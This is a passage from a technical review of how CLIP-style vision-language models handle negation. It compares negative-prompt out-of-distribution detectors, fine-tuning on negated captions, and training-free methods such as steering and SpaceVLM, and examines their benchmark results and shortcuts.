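They also tested look-alikes by dividing ImageNet itself into known and unknown classes. In the division closest to the wolf problem, 30 breeds of hunting dog are known and 55 other kinds of four-legged animal are unknown:

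| Detector | Uses negative prompts | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | no | 56.40% |
| CoOp | no | 50.76% |
| CLIPN | yes | 10.55% |
| MaxLogit | no | 8.69% |
| NegPrompt | yes | 7.60% |

MaxLogit is the largest class score before the softmax, and it does almost as well as NegPrompt. MCM probably does poorly here because a hunting dog matches several breeds about equally well, so no single class stands out. MaxLogit avoids this by skipping the softmax. Negative prompts may help in a similar way, by giving the softmax something other than dog breeds to compare the image with. In a different division, with common classes of all kinds on both sides, NegPrompt had a clearer lead, at 22.89% against 34.34% for MaxLogit.

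These gains may also depend on the training set-up. In *Self-Calibrated Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) re-ran LSN and NegPrompt with 16 photos per class, and both had a higher FPR95 than plain CoOp.

### Does the class name matter?

If a learned prompt means "not a dog", the word "dog" should matter, because without it there is nothing to negate. Nie and colleagues tested this by removing the class name, and also tested whether all classes can share one set of vectors. The table gives the average FPR95 on 100 ImageNet classes.

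| Prompts | Own vectors for each class, with name | Own vectors for each class, no name | Shared vectors, with name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 16.61% | 23.22% | 14.86% |
| Negative | 21.94% | 22.48% | 81.27% |

Without the name, the positive prompts do 6.6 points worse and the negative ones only half a point worse, which leaves the two about equal. This makes sense because both are then just classifiers learned from photos. A positive prompt gives its class a higher score when its vector matches the image well, and a negative prompt does so when its vector matches badly.

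This is good evidence that LSN's prompts don't need to negate a name. Each class has its own vectors, which can encode a description of "everything else" learned from the other 99 classes. It is weaker evidence that the prompts ignore the name when it is included, since the vectors could have made the name redundant without cancelling its effect.

The shared prompts are a better test of "not" because their vectors are the same for all classes, so only the class name distinguishes the negative prompt for "dog" from the one for "cat". To satisfy LSN's loss, the shared vectors must make the text encoder reverse the effect of whatever name follows, as a working "not" would. An FPR95 of 81.27% suggests that training found no such vectors, even though far more vectors were available than those for English words.

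Training may instead have missed a solution that exists. The shared prompts had an AUROC of 82.27%, much better than guessing, but this doesn't require a reversal. The score may have reflected how unevenly an image matches the class names, which is a clue to whether the image is familiar.

The figures in the bottom row are safe to compare only with one another. Elsewhere in the paper, LSN without learned positive prompts has an FPR95 of 14.58% rather than 21.94%. Nie and colleagues also don't state which score they used for the tests with shared and nameless prompts.

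### Templates that transfer to new names

NegPrompt seems to contradict this result, because its shared templates work, even for classes that had no training photos. Li and colleagues trained NegPrompt on the first 10% of the ImageNet classes, which in the usual order are all animals, and then inserted the names of the other 900 into the templates, including vehicles and furniture. The FPR95 was 25.86%, less than three points worse than with training on all the classes. CoOp trained on the same 10% had an FPR95 of 45.28%.

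Such transfer is unusual. *Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that earlier prompt-learning detectors get much worse when the known images come from classes or styles absent from training.

LSN's own prompts could not transfer this way, since a class without training photos would have no vectors. But the two experiments differ in ways that could produce the contrast even if NegPrompt has not learned a general operation that turns any name into its negation.

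The most important difference between LSN and NegPrompt is the loss. LSN's loss requires a shared template to reverse the effect of the class name, while NegPrompt's first loss only requires the template to cancel it. The easiest way to cancel it is for the template to outweigh the name, so that every negative prompt gets nearly the same vector. Such a template would transfer perfectly to new names because the names would no longer matter. NegPrompt's second loss counteracts this by keeping each negative prompt close to its class. But when its weight was set to zero, leaving no loss that rewarded using the name, the FPR95 rose by only about four points.

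NegPrompt and LSN also differ in their scores. NegPrompt's score always includes its positive prompts, so it would perform close to CoOp even if its negative templates were useless. LSN's 81.27% with shared prompts may come from a score without positive prompts. NegPrompt also initializes its negative templates from a working positive prompt, while LSN initializes its own randomly.

Replacing each class name in NegPrompt's trained templates with the name of another class, or leaving it out, would help to settle the question. If the detector worked just as well, the templates would be a general description of unfamiliar images. If it got much worse, the name would matter, but the templates could still mean something like "roughly a dog" instead of "not a dog".

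Comparing dogs and wolves that match "dog" equally well, the same comparison that would test CLIPN, could show whether a learned template means "not". Given the name "dog", a template that means "not" should rank the wolves above the dogs, and it should do the same for classes outside its training set. It should also rank a car above a dog, which a template meaning "roughly a dog" would not. The average FPR95 can't show this because it combines the negative prompts for all classes into one score.

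### Learning from labels that say what is absent

LSN and NegPrompt learn from photos with one label each. Multi-label recognition, in which a system lists all the objects in a photo, provides more direct examples of absence, because a photo can be labeled as containing no dog. *DualCoOp* (Sun, Hu and Saenko, 2022) learned pairs of positive and negative prompts for this task before either detector appeared.

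DualCoOp computes the probability $p$ that an object is present as one minus CLIPN's "no" probability, where $s$ and $n$ are the similarities to the positive and negative prompts. It computes these similarities for separate regions of the photo and combines them. The loss is $-(1-p)\ln p$ if the object is present. If the object is absent, the loss is $-q^2\ln(1-q)$ with $q = \max(p-0.05,\,0)$, so the many absences the model already predicts confidently don't affect training.

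One of Sun and colleagues' tests applies shared templates to new classes, much like NegPrompt's transfer test. They trained on 48 COCO object classes and tested on 17 others, letting the model name three objects per photo. They reported F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Prompts | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten pair, "a photo of a" and "a photo without a" | 63.6% | 36.5% |
| Learned positive prompt | 77.5% | 44.5% |
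| Learned negative prompt | 23.0% | 13.2% |
| Both learned prompts | 87.6% | 50.3% |

If the negative template meant "without", the three objects whose negative prompts match the photo worst should be the ones in it. Choosing objects this way found only 23.0% of those in the photos, compared with 17.6% expected from picking three of the 17 names at random. When the test also included the 48 training classes, it found 3.0%, below the 4.6% expected from random picks. Even with labels for absence, a shared negative template did not reverse the effect of the object names.

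Yet the same kind of template raises F1 by almost six points when combined with the positive one. The gain doesn't come from extra vectors, because a pair with half as many vectors each did slightly better, at 51.0%. Nie and colleagues suggest that DualCoOp's negative prompts act as a threshold for the positive ones. The formula supports this, because $p$ exceeds one half exactly when $s$ exceeds $n$. As with CLIPN, a threshold that differs from one name to another can improve results without encoding what absence looks like.

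Nie and colleagues found that DualCoOp also works as an OOD detector. On 100 ImageNet classes with the older ResNet-50 image encoder, its FPR95 was 23.47%, better than MCM's 41.21% but worse than LSN's 19.70%.

### Is the text encoder any help?

A learned negative prompt passes through CLIP's text encoder, so it could draw on what the encoder has learned about language. If the prompt really expresses "not", it should work better than a vector trained from scratch. *Rethinking Prompting Strategies for Multi-Label Recognition with Partial Annotations* (Rawlekar, Bhatnagar and Ahuja, 2024) tested this by replacing one or both of DualCoOp's prompts with such vectors.

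In PositiveCoOp, a prompt represents the presence of an object and a freely trained vector represents its absence. NegativeCoOp does the reverse. A third system uses no text, only a trained layer on top of CLIP's image features. The figures are mAP, averaged over training sets with 10% to 90% of the labels.

| System | Presence | Absence | COCO | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PositiveCoOp | prompt | free vector | 83.2% | 93.6% |
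| DualCoOp | prompt | prompt | 81.9% | 93.2% |
| Image features only | trained layer | trained layer | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| NegativeCoOp | free vector | prompt | 81.6% | 90.8% |

Using the text encoder to represent presence helps, but using it to represent absence makes results worse. PositiveCoOp differs from DualCoOp only in how it represents absence, and it does better on both datasets. NegativeCoOp does worse than the system without text. With only 10% of the labels on COCO, PositiveCoOp still led DualCoOp by 79.8% to 78.7%, even though the encoder's knowledge should help most when labels are scarce.

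The differences are small, apart from NegativeCoOp's result on VOC2007. The training procedure may explain some of them, since the free vectors used a learning rate 500 times higher than the prompts. But the comparison gives no sign that the encoder contributes a usable concept of absence.

Rawlekar and colleagues blame CLIP's training captions. They also compared the text vectors directly, using the 80 object names in COCO. Pairs such as "Photo of a dog" and "Not a photo of a dog" had an average cosine similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.53 for paraphrases such as "Photo of a dog" and "Picture of a dog". With 85 templates instead of one, the paraphrases were more similar, at 0.61 compared with 0.56 for the negated pairs. In both comparisons, adding "not" changed the vector about as much as a rewording that keeps the meaning.

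A useful test for LSN would be to similarly replace its negative prompts with freely trained vectors. If the vectors worked as well, LSN would not need the text encoder for its negative prompts. Removing the class names has only a small effect, which suggests that the encoder may be unnecessary there.

### Later methods

Some later methods give learned prompts a more specific starting point. According to the overview in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026), LAPT starts its prompts from negative labels, the nouns that NegLabel uses, and then tunes them. This approach doesn't depend on CLIP understanding "not".

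*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps a negation but applies it to a feature instead of a class. Its method, PNPS, groups similar known classes, then asks a language model which features distinguish, for example, a tiger from a wolf, bear, leopard and lion. If the answer is striped fur, the positive prompt for the tiger is "a photo of a tiger, which has striped fur", and one of the negative prompts for the wolf is "a photo of a wolf, which has no striped fur".

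PNPS's negative prompt "a wolf without the tiger's features" is true of a wolf, so it should match wolf photos well, whereas LSN's negative prompt for "wolf" should match them badly. PNPS also doesn't rely on CLIP to understand "no". Its developers, He and colleagues, acknowledge that the frozen text encoder may fail to express "no", so they train one matrix to adjust the text vectors and another to adjust the image vectors. For a wolf photo, training favours "a wolf without the tiger's features" over "a tiger without the wolf's features". The two prompts name different animals, so the matrices could satisfy this loss using the names alone.

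The prompts then guide a graph neural network, which passes information between them and small patches of the image. The final score uses only the resulting image features. PNPS had an average AUROC of 93.80% with the 100 CIFAR-100 classes as the known classes and GPT-4o as the language model, compared with about 90.6% for NegPrompt and 88.8% for CLIPN. With the other four language models, PNPS scored between 92.06% and 92.73%.

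Without the graph network, the tuned prompts did slightly worse than CLIPN, so the lead comes mainly from processing the image features. In another ablation, the negative prompts alone beat the positive ones alone. He and colleagues take this as a sign that negative prompts mark the boundaries between classes better. But the negative prompts also contain the class name and mention features of several similar classes, which makes them richer descriptions even if "no" has no effect. Retraining with "no" deleted from the prompts would show whether the word contributes anything.

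## Does training on negated captions fix the problem?

CLIP's ordinary training does little to teach it what "not" means, so several groups have trained it further on captions that contain negation. Their models score far higher than CLIP on some negation tests and no higher on others. Four of them, CoN-CLIP, NegationCLIP, TNG-CLIP and Omni-NegCLIP, freeze CLIP's image encoder and retrain its text encoder. These four differ mainly in whether the negated captions are true or false of the photos.

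### False and true negations

CoN-CLIP trains mostly on negated captions that are false. In *Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) used a language model to rewrite captions from CC3M so that they deny something in the photo. For example, "A city street with colorful billboards" became "A city street without billboards". The resulting dataset, CC-Neg, has 228,246 photos, each with one true caption and one negated caption. They also matched each negated caption with a distractor, an image that roughly fits it. For a photo of a building at sunset, the distractor shows a building but no sunset.

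CoN-CLIP's loss averages three contrastive terms, which set these requirements:

- A photo must match its own caption better than any other caption in the batch, including the negated ones.
- A caption must match its own photo better than any other photo or distractor.
- A distractor must match its negated caption better than any other caption.

A negated caption is the right answer only in the distractor term.

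NegationCLIP, by Park and colleagues, trains CLIP on captions with true negations. Given a COCO caption, a language model proposes an object that could plausibly be in the photo. If a multimodal model confirms that the object is absent, the language model adds this to the caption. This produced 147,000 captions. Another 82,000 come from questions about photos where the answer is "no", so they also negate actions and attributes. Training uses CLIP's ordinary loss.

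Alhamoud and colleagues, who built NegBench, did something similar with about 10 million images from CC12M, a larger dataset related to CC3M. They used an object detector to check which objects were present and absent. The resulting CC12M-NegCap dataset has three captions per image that mention absent objects, about 30 million in total. CC12M-NegMCQ has one true statement and three false ones per image, and CC12M-NegFull combines the two datasets.

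*TNG-CLIP* (Cai, Thomason and Rostami, 2025) avoids this preparation by generating the negated captions during training, which adds only 2.5% to the training time. For each photo, its program finds the most similar photo in the batch, takes a noun from that photo's caption and puts it into a template such as "There is {caption}, but not a {obj} around." The noun usually changes from one pass through the data to the next. Because the program checks only the captions, it can write "but not a boy" for a photo that shows a boy if the photo's caption doesn't mention him. Each photo also gets a negated version of an unrelated photo's caption, much as in CLIPN.

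Omni-NegCLIP, by Xu, combines false negations from CC-Neg with true ones about absent objects. It retrains only the first six of the text encoder's twelve layers, because Xu found that the early layers learned negation better than the later ones.

### Losses that give "not" some weight

Alhamoud's group used CLIP's ordinary loss for the captions and a multiple-choice loss for the sets of four statements. If $s_{i,j}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and its $j$-th statement, and $c_i$ is the number of the true statement, then the loss over $M$ images is

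$$L_{\text{MCQ}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ln\frac{e^{s_{i,c_i}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}e^{s_{i,j}/\tau}}$$

This removes the main reason CLIP could ignore "not", because the model may now have to choose between captions with the same main words and opposite meanings for a single image. Suppose an image's four captions include the correct one, "a person but no fork", and also "a fork but no person". A model that treats text as a bag of words gives both the same score, so its loss for that image is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Guessing uniformly among all four would give a loss of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

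The full objective is a weighted sum:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{CLIP}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{MCQ}}$$

Even a small weight on the multiple-choice loss has a large effect. Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.99 raised accuracy on NegBench's COCO questions from 47.3% to 54.4%, but reduced recall@5 on ordinary COCO captions from 58.5% to 54.2%. Training with only the multiple-choice loss raised accuracy to 59.4%.

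TNG-CLIP replaces half of CLIP's loss with noise. Each caption must still pick out its own image, but each image gets a random caption from the batch as its "correct" answer. With $N$ images and three captions per image, the average of this loss over the random draws is

$$-\frac{1}{3N}\sum_{j=1}^{3N}\ln p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the softmax probability of caption $j$. This has the same form as NegPrompt's first loss, and it is smallest when the image matches all the captions equally. It therefore teaches nothing about which caption is true, but it does restrain the model from fitting the artificial captions too closely. When Cai and colleagues removed the noise, retrieval became much worse.

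Omni-NegCLIP has six loss terms. One pushes each caption away from a version that adds a true negation, even though both describe the photo correctly. This teaches the encoder to mark a text as negated, but doesn't teach it which images the negation rules out. A more important term pulls the image towards the negated caption. Removing it lowered accuracy on NegRefCOCOg, the test with two similar objects in one photo, from 64.55% to 54.77%.

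### What ordinary captions achieve on their own

Any further training can improve CLIP's retrieval, with or without negations. Alhamoud's group therefore also fine-tuned CLIP on the original CC12M captions, a control that most other papers lack. These are the results on COCO:

| Training data | Recall@5, original captions | Recall@5, negated captions | Four-way questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (CLIP) | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
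| CC12M | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| CC12M-NegCap | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| CC12M-NegFull | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

NegCap raises recall on negated queries by almost ten points, but ordinary captions account for two thirds of that. The other 3.3 points come from the negated captions, since the images are the same. The negated captions also reduce the gap between original and negated queries from 6.8 points in CLIP to 0.7.

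A model can have a small gap without rejecting images that contain the unwanted object, because it can do well in an ordinary collection just by ignoring the negated phrase.

The gain on the four-way questions is much larger, and training on ordinary captions can't explain it because that lowered accuracy. Accuracy was almost 20 points higher with NegFull than with ordinary captions. NegCLIP improved even more with NegFull, from 28.6% to 56.2%, while training on CC12M captions left it at 28.9%. CLIP also improved on questions about videos, from 32.1% to 44.9%.

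Part of the improvement may come from the similarity between the training statements and the test questions. They have the same format, and versions of the same language model wrote both, though the images come from different collections. Training on NegFull also gives worse retrieval on negated queries than training on ordinary CC12M captions, and on the videos its recall of 43.9% is below the original CLIP's 45.8%.

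### When the negated caption is always wrong

CoN-CLIP's best-known result is 99.70% accuracy on 40,000 CC-Neg examples held out from training, compared with 65.70% for CLIP. The model has to decide whether the true caption or the negated one fits the photo better. But the negated caption is always false, so a program could get almost every question right without the photo by picking the caption that doesn't contain "no", "not" or "without".

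CoN-CLIP's training directly teaches the model to reject negated captions, because the loss term for photos treats every negated caption in the batch as wrong. When Singh's group trained with that term alone, so that a negated caption was never the right answer, accuracy was 99.76%, slightly higher than with the full loss. The score therefore shows that the model can spot a negation and reject the caption, but not that it compares the negation with the photo.

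Singh and colleagues also tested CoN-CLIP on eight ordinary image-classification datasets, using prompts such as "this is not a photo of a dog". A model that understands "not" should match each image least strongly to the prompt that names its correct class, so its accuracy should fall sharply. CLIP's accuracy fell by only 0.98 points, while CoN-CLIP's fell by 62.03. Singh and colleagues take this larger drop as evidence that CoN-CLIP correctly rejects the named class.

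Adding "not" would also lower accuracy if the model lost the class name altogether. CoN-CLIP's accuracy averaged 73.95% with ordinary prompts and about 12% with "not". Guessing would give about 2% across these datasets, and real negation would give less. A model with the same vector for every negated prompt would therefore have shown a larger drop than CoN-CLIP did. The remaining 12% suggests that CoN-CLIP still matches some photos to the negated prompt that names their class.

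CoN-CLIP's gains on other tasks don't depend on negated captions either. SugarCREPE tests whether a model prefers a true caption to a slightly altered one, such as one with an object swapped. CLIP averaged about 71.5% across the three kinds of alteration, and CoN-CLIP averaged 75.9%. A version of CoN-CLIP with no negated captions in its loss, trained only to match true captions with photos against other photos and distractors, averaged 76.8%. That version got only 56.07% on CC-Neg.

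### CoN-CLIP's collapse

Alhamoud's group plotted CLIP's and CoN-CLIP's text vectors for 24 plain and 24 negated captions per object. CLIP mixed the two kinds together. CoN-CLIP separated them clearly, but it put the negated captions for all objects close to a single point, so "no dog" and "no cat" had almost the same vector. Captions such as "A but not B" also ended up near that point.

A detector could do little with such vectors, because "not a dog" and "not a car" would give nearly the same answer.

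The effect also appears in retrieval. Sammani and colleagues found that CoN-CLIP often retrieves images unrelated to a negated query, such as photos of a toilet when they asked for a kitchen with no fridge.

The distractor term in CoN-CLIP's loss should have discouraged negated captions from collapsing to a single vector. If all 256 negated captions in a batch had the same vector, no distractor image could be matched to its own caption, and the term could never fall below $\ln 256 \approx 5.5$. The collapse is incomplete. On SimpleNeg, Sammani's set of 900 short queries, CoN-CLIP's top image was right 31.7% of the time, which would be impossible if it returned the same image for every query. But the original CLIP scored 46.0%, so the training reduced accuracy on these queries.

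CoN-CLIP's success on CC-Neg doesn't carry over to NegBench either. *Not Just What's There* reports that it got 25.70% of the four-way COCO questions right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Cai's group measured 15.70%, with only 0.05% on questions whose correct answer is affirmative. That would mean CoN-CLIP almost always picks a statement with a negation, the opposite of what CC-Neg rewards. The exact figure is doubtful because Cai's group also gives only 16.28% for the original CLIP, close to the low NegBench appendix figure that a later rerun contradicted, but nobody has found CoN-CLIP to be good at these questions.

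### How far the other gains carry over

NegationCLIP does better than CLIP on tests where a negated text can be true. With ViT-B/32, it raised accuracy on VALSE's choice between presence and absence from 70.97% to 80.15%. On NegRefCOCOg, accuracy rose from 57.73% to 64.09%, and the three larger models gained nearly as much. CoN-CLIP scored 71.72% and 55.45% on the same tests, so it was no better than CLIP overall.

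Xu tested CoN-CLIP and NegationCLIP on each other's benchmarks, with slightly different results for NegRefCOCOg:

| Model (ViT-B/32) | CC-Neg | NegRefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.70% | 57.73% |
| CoN-CLIP | 99.70% | 55.23% |
| NegationCLIP | 66.20% | 63.86% |
| Omni-NegCLIP | 99.60% | 64.55% |

A model that understood negation should do well in both columns. NegationCLIP was trained on true negations and barely improved at recognising false ones. This is surprising, since even a model that ignored the phrase "without billboards" should score the caption with billboards higher, because it names one more thing in the photo. In NegationCLIP, the negated word evidently still keeps much of its ordinary meaning.

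Omni-NegCLIP does well on both tests, but it trained on both kinds of data. It may have learned what negation means, or only a separate response to each caption style. Its false negations come from web captions in CC3M, so it could be using style to identify them. NegBench's four-way questions would be a good way to check, because they mix true and false negations in the same style.

TNG-CLIP's lead over the other models is uncertain. In Cai's tests, it got 52.5% of the COCO questions right, compared with 46.9% for CLIP trained on NegFull, but Alhamoud reports 54.4% for the NegFull model. On VALSE, Cai reports 81.64% for TNG-CLIP and 80.15% for NegationCLIP, but this comparison is also uncertain because Cai's figure for the original CLIP, 65.16%, is almost six points below Park's.

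Changing the negations on every pass seems to help a little. Cai and colleagues trained ten models this way and ten on captions saved from a single pass. The models trained on changing captions averaged 51.61% on the COCO questions, and those trained on fixed captions averaged 49.52%, with standard deviations of about one point. The difference is too consistent to be chance, but it is small compared with the total gain.

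A detector also depends on CLIP's ordinary ability to recognise the known classes, which fine-tuning can damage. NegationCLIP lost about one point of ImageNet accuracy with ViT-B/32 and gained slightly with the largest model. The results for CoN-CLIP conflict. Singh's group found no change with ViT-B/32, Park's group found a gain of one point, and *Not Just What's There* reports a drop from 53.87% to 50.98%.

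### Correct images marked as wrong

NegBench's retrieval scores can also understate a model's accuracy because the benchmark accepts only one image per caption. A model loses points for returning another photo that fits, such as a second empty kitchen.

CLIP ranked the expected image first for 24% of the captions, but one of the multimodal models that Sammani's group used as judges found CLIP's top image suitable for 39.4%. Contrastive training on negated captions has the same flaw, because the loss penalises the model for matching a caption with any other image in the batch, even one that fits the caption.

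Sammani's group used the judge to compare the fine-tuned models. The table gives the results for the first image retrieved. The third column is the second divided by the first, which is the share of otherwise suitable images that also lack the negated object.

| Model (ViT-B/32) | NegBench, fits the rest of the caption | NegBench, also lacks the object | Share that lacks the object | SimpleNeg, meets both conditions |
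|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 46.7% | 39.4% | 84% | 46.0% |
| CoN-CLIP | 46.6% | 40.8% | 88% | 31.7% |
| NegCLIP | 60.9% | 51.7% | 85% | 47.7% |
| CLIP tuned on CC12M negations | 49.0% | 42.7% | 87% | 55.9% |

On NegBench, the CC12M-tuned model gains only 3.3 points over CLIP. NegCLIP does best by far, but only because it is better at finding the right scene. When they find the right scene, all four models avoid the negated object about equally often. CLIP already does so 84% of the time, most likely because few suitable images contain the object. This test therefore can't show much improvement in negation.

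SimpleNeg's queries mention at most two things to include and one to leave out, and the models search 25,000 COCO photos. The CC12M-tuned model leads CLIP by almost ten points on this test. The gain is too large to be chance, but its cause is unclear. Sammani's group didn't test a model tuned on ordinary CC12M captions, and in Alhamoud's experiment that tuning accounted for most of the recall gain. The SimpleNeg results also don't distinguish images of the wrong scene from images that contain the unwanted object.

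The judge can miss a small object and count it as absent. Alhamoud's group notes that multimodal models also tend to answer "yes" too often, which would make too many images seem to fit the scene and too many seem to contain the negated object. Sammani and colleagues used three judges, and the CC12M-tuned model led on SimpleNeg by between 8.1 and 9.9 points with each. But all three judges are versions of Qwen3-VL, so they may make the same mistakes. The comparison between models is probably more reliable than the percentages, because the same judge scores every model. How well the judge handles negation matters less, because it only has to detect whether the object is there.

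Sammani's group also built a test with unusual scenes, such as a giraffe that is not outdoors. CLIP ranked a correct image first for six of the ten queries, the CC12M-tuned model for five, and CoN-CLIP for none. The group suggests that fine-tuning on artificial captions makes a model less robust, but CLIP and the CC12M-tuned model differ by only one query.

### "No effusion" in chest X-rays

Negation matters in medicine because reports often state what a patient does not have. *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning* (Vu and Sheshappanavar, 2025) fine-tuned the text encoder of CheXagent, a model for chest X-rays, on 230 images. Half of them showed a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The test used 99 prompts and 70 other images, half with an effusion, and measured how many of the ten best matches were correct.

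Training with CLIP's ordinary loss improved accuracy on negated and mixed prompts by about 10%. Training with a version of CoN-CLIP's loss, which contrasts each image and prompt with an opposite pair, improved it by nearly 15%. Both made the model slightly worse on positive prompts. The ordinary loss is clearly at a disadvantage here, because about half of the prompts in a batch are true of any given image, but the loss treats all but one as wrong.

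This gain is useful for the task, but it is weak evidence that the model understands negation. Because the dataset covers a single condition, the model can learn "no pleural effusion" as the label for a second class without working out its meaning from "no" and "pleural effusion". Vu and Sheshappanavar point out that the small dataset and single condition leave it unclear how well the results generalise. Testing the same model on "no pneumonia", without training it on that phrase, would show whether it had learned anything about "no".

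They also plotted the text vectors and found that positive and negated prompts formed more distinct groups after training. This separation is not enough, since CoN-CLIP's vectors also separate negated from plain text but hardly distinguish one negated object from another.

### Leaving out the name or reversing it

Training on negated captions could teach the text encoder either to treat "no dog" as if it didn't mention a dog, or to match "no dog" less closely with images of dogs than with images of other animals. As explained earlier, a detector needs the second behavior.

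Most of the tests don't require a model to reverse the effect of a negated name. The table compares the best fine-tuned ViT-B/32 models with a rough estimate of how a model would score if it left out every negated name but never reversed a name's effect.

| Test | Guessing | Leaving out the name | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Neg | 50% | high | 99.7% (CoN-CLIP) |
| VALSE | 50% | high | 81.6% (TNG-CLIP) |
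| NegBench COCO questions, correct answer only denies | 25% | about 50% | 44.8% (TNG-CLIP) |
| NegRefCOCOg | 50% | about 50% | 64.6% (Omni-NegCLIP) |

On VALSE, "There are no giraffes" would become a vague sentence that fits every photo about equally. "There are some giraffes" would score higher only when giraffes are visible, which is the correct behaviour. The negated text would only set a threshold, as it does in CLIPN.

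A model that ignores negated names could still get about half of the four-way questions right when they resemble the one for NegBench's photo of a motorbike without people. It could reject two of the false statements because they describe a person as present, which fits the photo badly. The other two options are "no person", which is true, and "no motorbike", which is false. The model couldn't tell these apart without the negated names, so it would have to guess. The actual gains on these questions therefore don't prove that any model has learned to reverse the meaning of a negated name.

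NegRefCOCOg provides the best evidence that training on negated captions fixes the problem. Both parts of the photo show the same kind of object, so a model that ignored "open" in "a refrigerator that is not open" would have no basis for choosing between them. Training improved results by about six points across four sizes of CLIP, but the gains may not come entirely from negation. Park's group also trained on captions that negate random objects, which give little information about the photo, and still got between 40% and 68% of the full gain. The photos in both the training data and the test come from COCO, so additional training on COCO captions may explain some of the improvement. Training on the same captions without negations would show how much.

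Tests with image generators give no clearer answer, because a generator only needs a text vector with no trace of a hat to draw a man without one. Some generators use CLIP's text encoder to encode the prompt. Park and colleagues replaced that encoder with NegationCLIP's in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the share of images that showed the subject and omitted the negated feature rose from 29.5% to 44.9%. Cai's group raised a similar score from 32.60% to 45.65% with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the new encoder also made the generator worse at drawing the objects that the prompt called for.

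Fine-tuned models still respond to the name in "no X", the simplest wording. In the ranking test by Alshehri and colleagues, described earlier, these models ordered at most 19% of pairs correctly with this wording, whereas leaving out the name would have given about half.

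## Can "not" be computed outside the text encoder?

Even after extra training, CLIP's text encoder tends to match "no dog" with photos of dogs. Several groups therefore leave the encoders unchanged and handle negation in a separate step. Most of their methods use CLIP to measure how closely a photo matches "dog", which it does well, and then apply a formula that turns a close match into a low score.

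### Steering

Steering, a method from Sammani and colleagues, doesn't need to know which object a query negates. It reuses their classifier for negated captions, which they trained on 4,000 COCO captions and versions of them that a language model had negated. In each layer of the text encoder, the classifier's weights define a direction that points from plain captions towards negated ones. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the vector at the caption's end marker and $\mathbf{w}$ is this direction, scaled to length 1, steering replaces $\mathbf{h}$ with

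$$\mathbf{h}' = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\mathbf{w}$$

The strength $\alpha$ is 0.13, and the change applies to every layer.

On SimpleNeg, the set of 900 short queries, steering raised the share of correct first images from 44.9% to 54.3%, according to the largest of the three judge models. CLIP tuned on millions of negated captions scored 53.1% with this judge, but scored slightly higher than steering with the other two. On the ten queries about unusual scenes, steering got eight right and plain CLIP got six.

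Steering adds very little computation and needs no training images, but it requires a way to detect which queries contain a negation. The reported gain may be slightly overstated, because Sammani's group seems to have chosen $\alpha$ by its accuracy on the same queries. It is also unclear why the method works. Steering adds the same direction for "no fridge" as for "no cashier", so any effect specific to fridges has to arise in the remaining layers. Testing random directions of the same length would show whether this particular direction matters.

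### Predicting what the text denies

CLIPGlasses, the method in *Not Just What's There*, adds small trained modules to a frozen CLIP. One module reads the text encoder's vectors for a caption such as "no dog" and predicts the vector that CLIP would give to "This image shows a dog". Another looks at both the image and the text and outputs a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The score is

$$S = s - \lambda \max(s_{\text{neg}}, 0)$$

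where $s$ is the ordinary similarity between image and caption, and $s_{\text{neg}}$ is the image's similarity to the predicted vector. A small classifier switches the penalty off for captions without a negation.

The CLIPGlasses modules were trained on 188,000 images from CC-Neg, where the negated caption is always false. CLIPGlasses got 96.56% right on that benchmark, but only 34.51% on NegBench's four-way COCO questions. Other groups measured about 39% for plain CLIP on those questions, a baseline missing from the paper's comparison.

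The formula may explain the contrast because it can lower the score of a negated caption but never raise it. This helps when negated captions are always false and hurts when they are true. A negated caption also tends to score higher for photos of the object it names. CLIP gives "no dog" and "dog" similar vectors, so $s$ and $s_{\text{neg}}$ are both close to the similarity to "dog", and the score is roughly $(1-\lambda)s$. Since $\lambda$ is below 1, the score is still higher for photos of dogs unless $\lambda$ is much higher for them.

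### Close to one text and far from another

*SpaceVLM* (Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi, 2025) treats "not a dog" as the region outside the cluster of vectors around "dog". A language model splits a query such as "a beach but no people" into two phrases, "a beach" and "people". Each phrase's text vector is the centre of a cap on the sphere of possible vectors. The cap contains every vector whose cosine with the centre is at least $t$. Images that fit the query should lie inside the "beach" cap and outside the "people" cap.

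The method then scores images by their similarity to the middle of this region. Let $\mathbf{a}$ be the wanted text's vector, $\mathbf{n}$ the unwanted one's, $\theta$ the angle between them and $\alpha = \arccos t$ the radius of the caps. The middle is

$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{\sin(\alpha+\theta/2)\,\mathbf{a} - \sin(\alpha-\theta/2)\,\mathbf{n}}{\sin\theta}$$

The paper's equation has a plus sign in place of the minus, but its pseudocode has the minus, which the geometry requires.

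The score is therefore a weighted difference between two ordinary similarities. The best values of $t$ lie between 0.90 and 0.95, where the weight on the unwanted text can be small or even have the wrong sign. If the cosine between the two texts is below $2t^2-1$ (0.62 for $t=0.90$ and about 0.81 for $t=0.95$), the caps don't overlap and the formula adds some of $\mathbf{n}$ instead of subtracting it.

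Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues say that no single vector can represent negation, although their own method ultimately produces one. They suppose that a vector for "not a cat" has a similarity of at least $b$ to every image without a cat, and a lower similarity to every image with one. They then prove that $b$ can't be positive, because no vector is similar to a large number of unrelated images at once. But $b$ can be negative. For example, a reversed "cat" vector might have a similarity of −0.30 to images of cats and −0.20 or more to all other images, which would separate the two groups.

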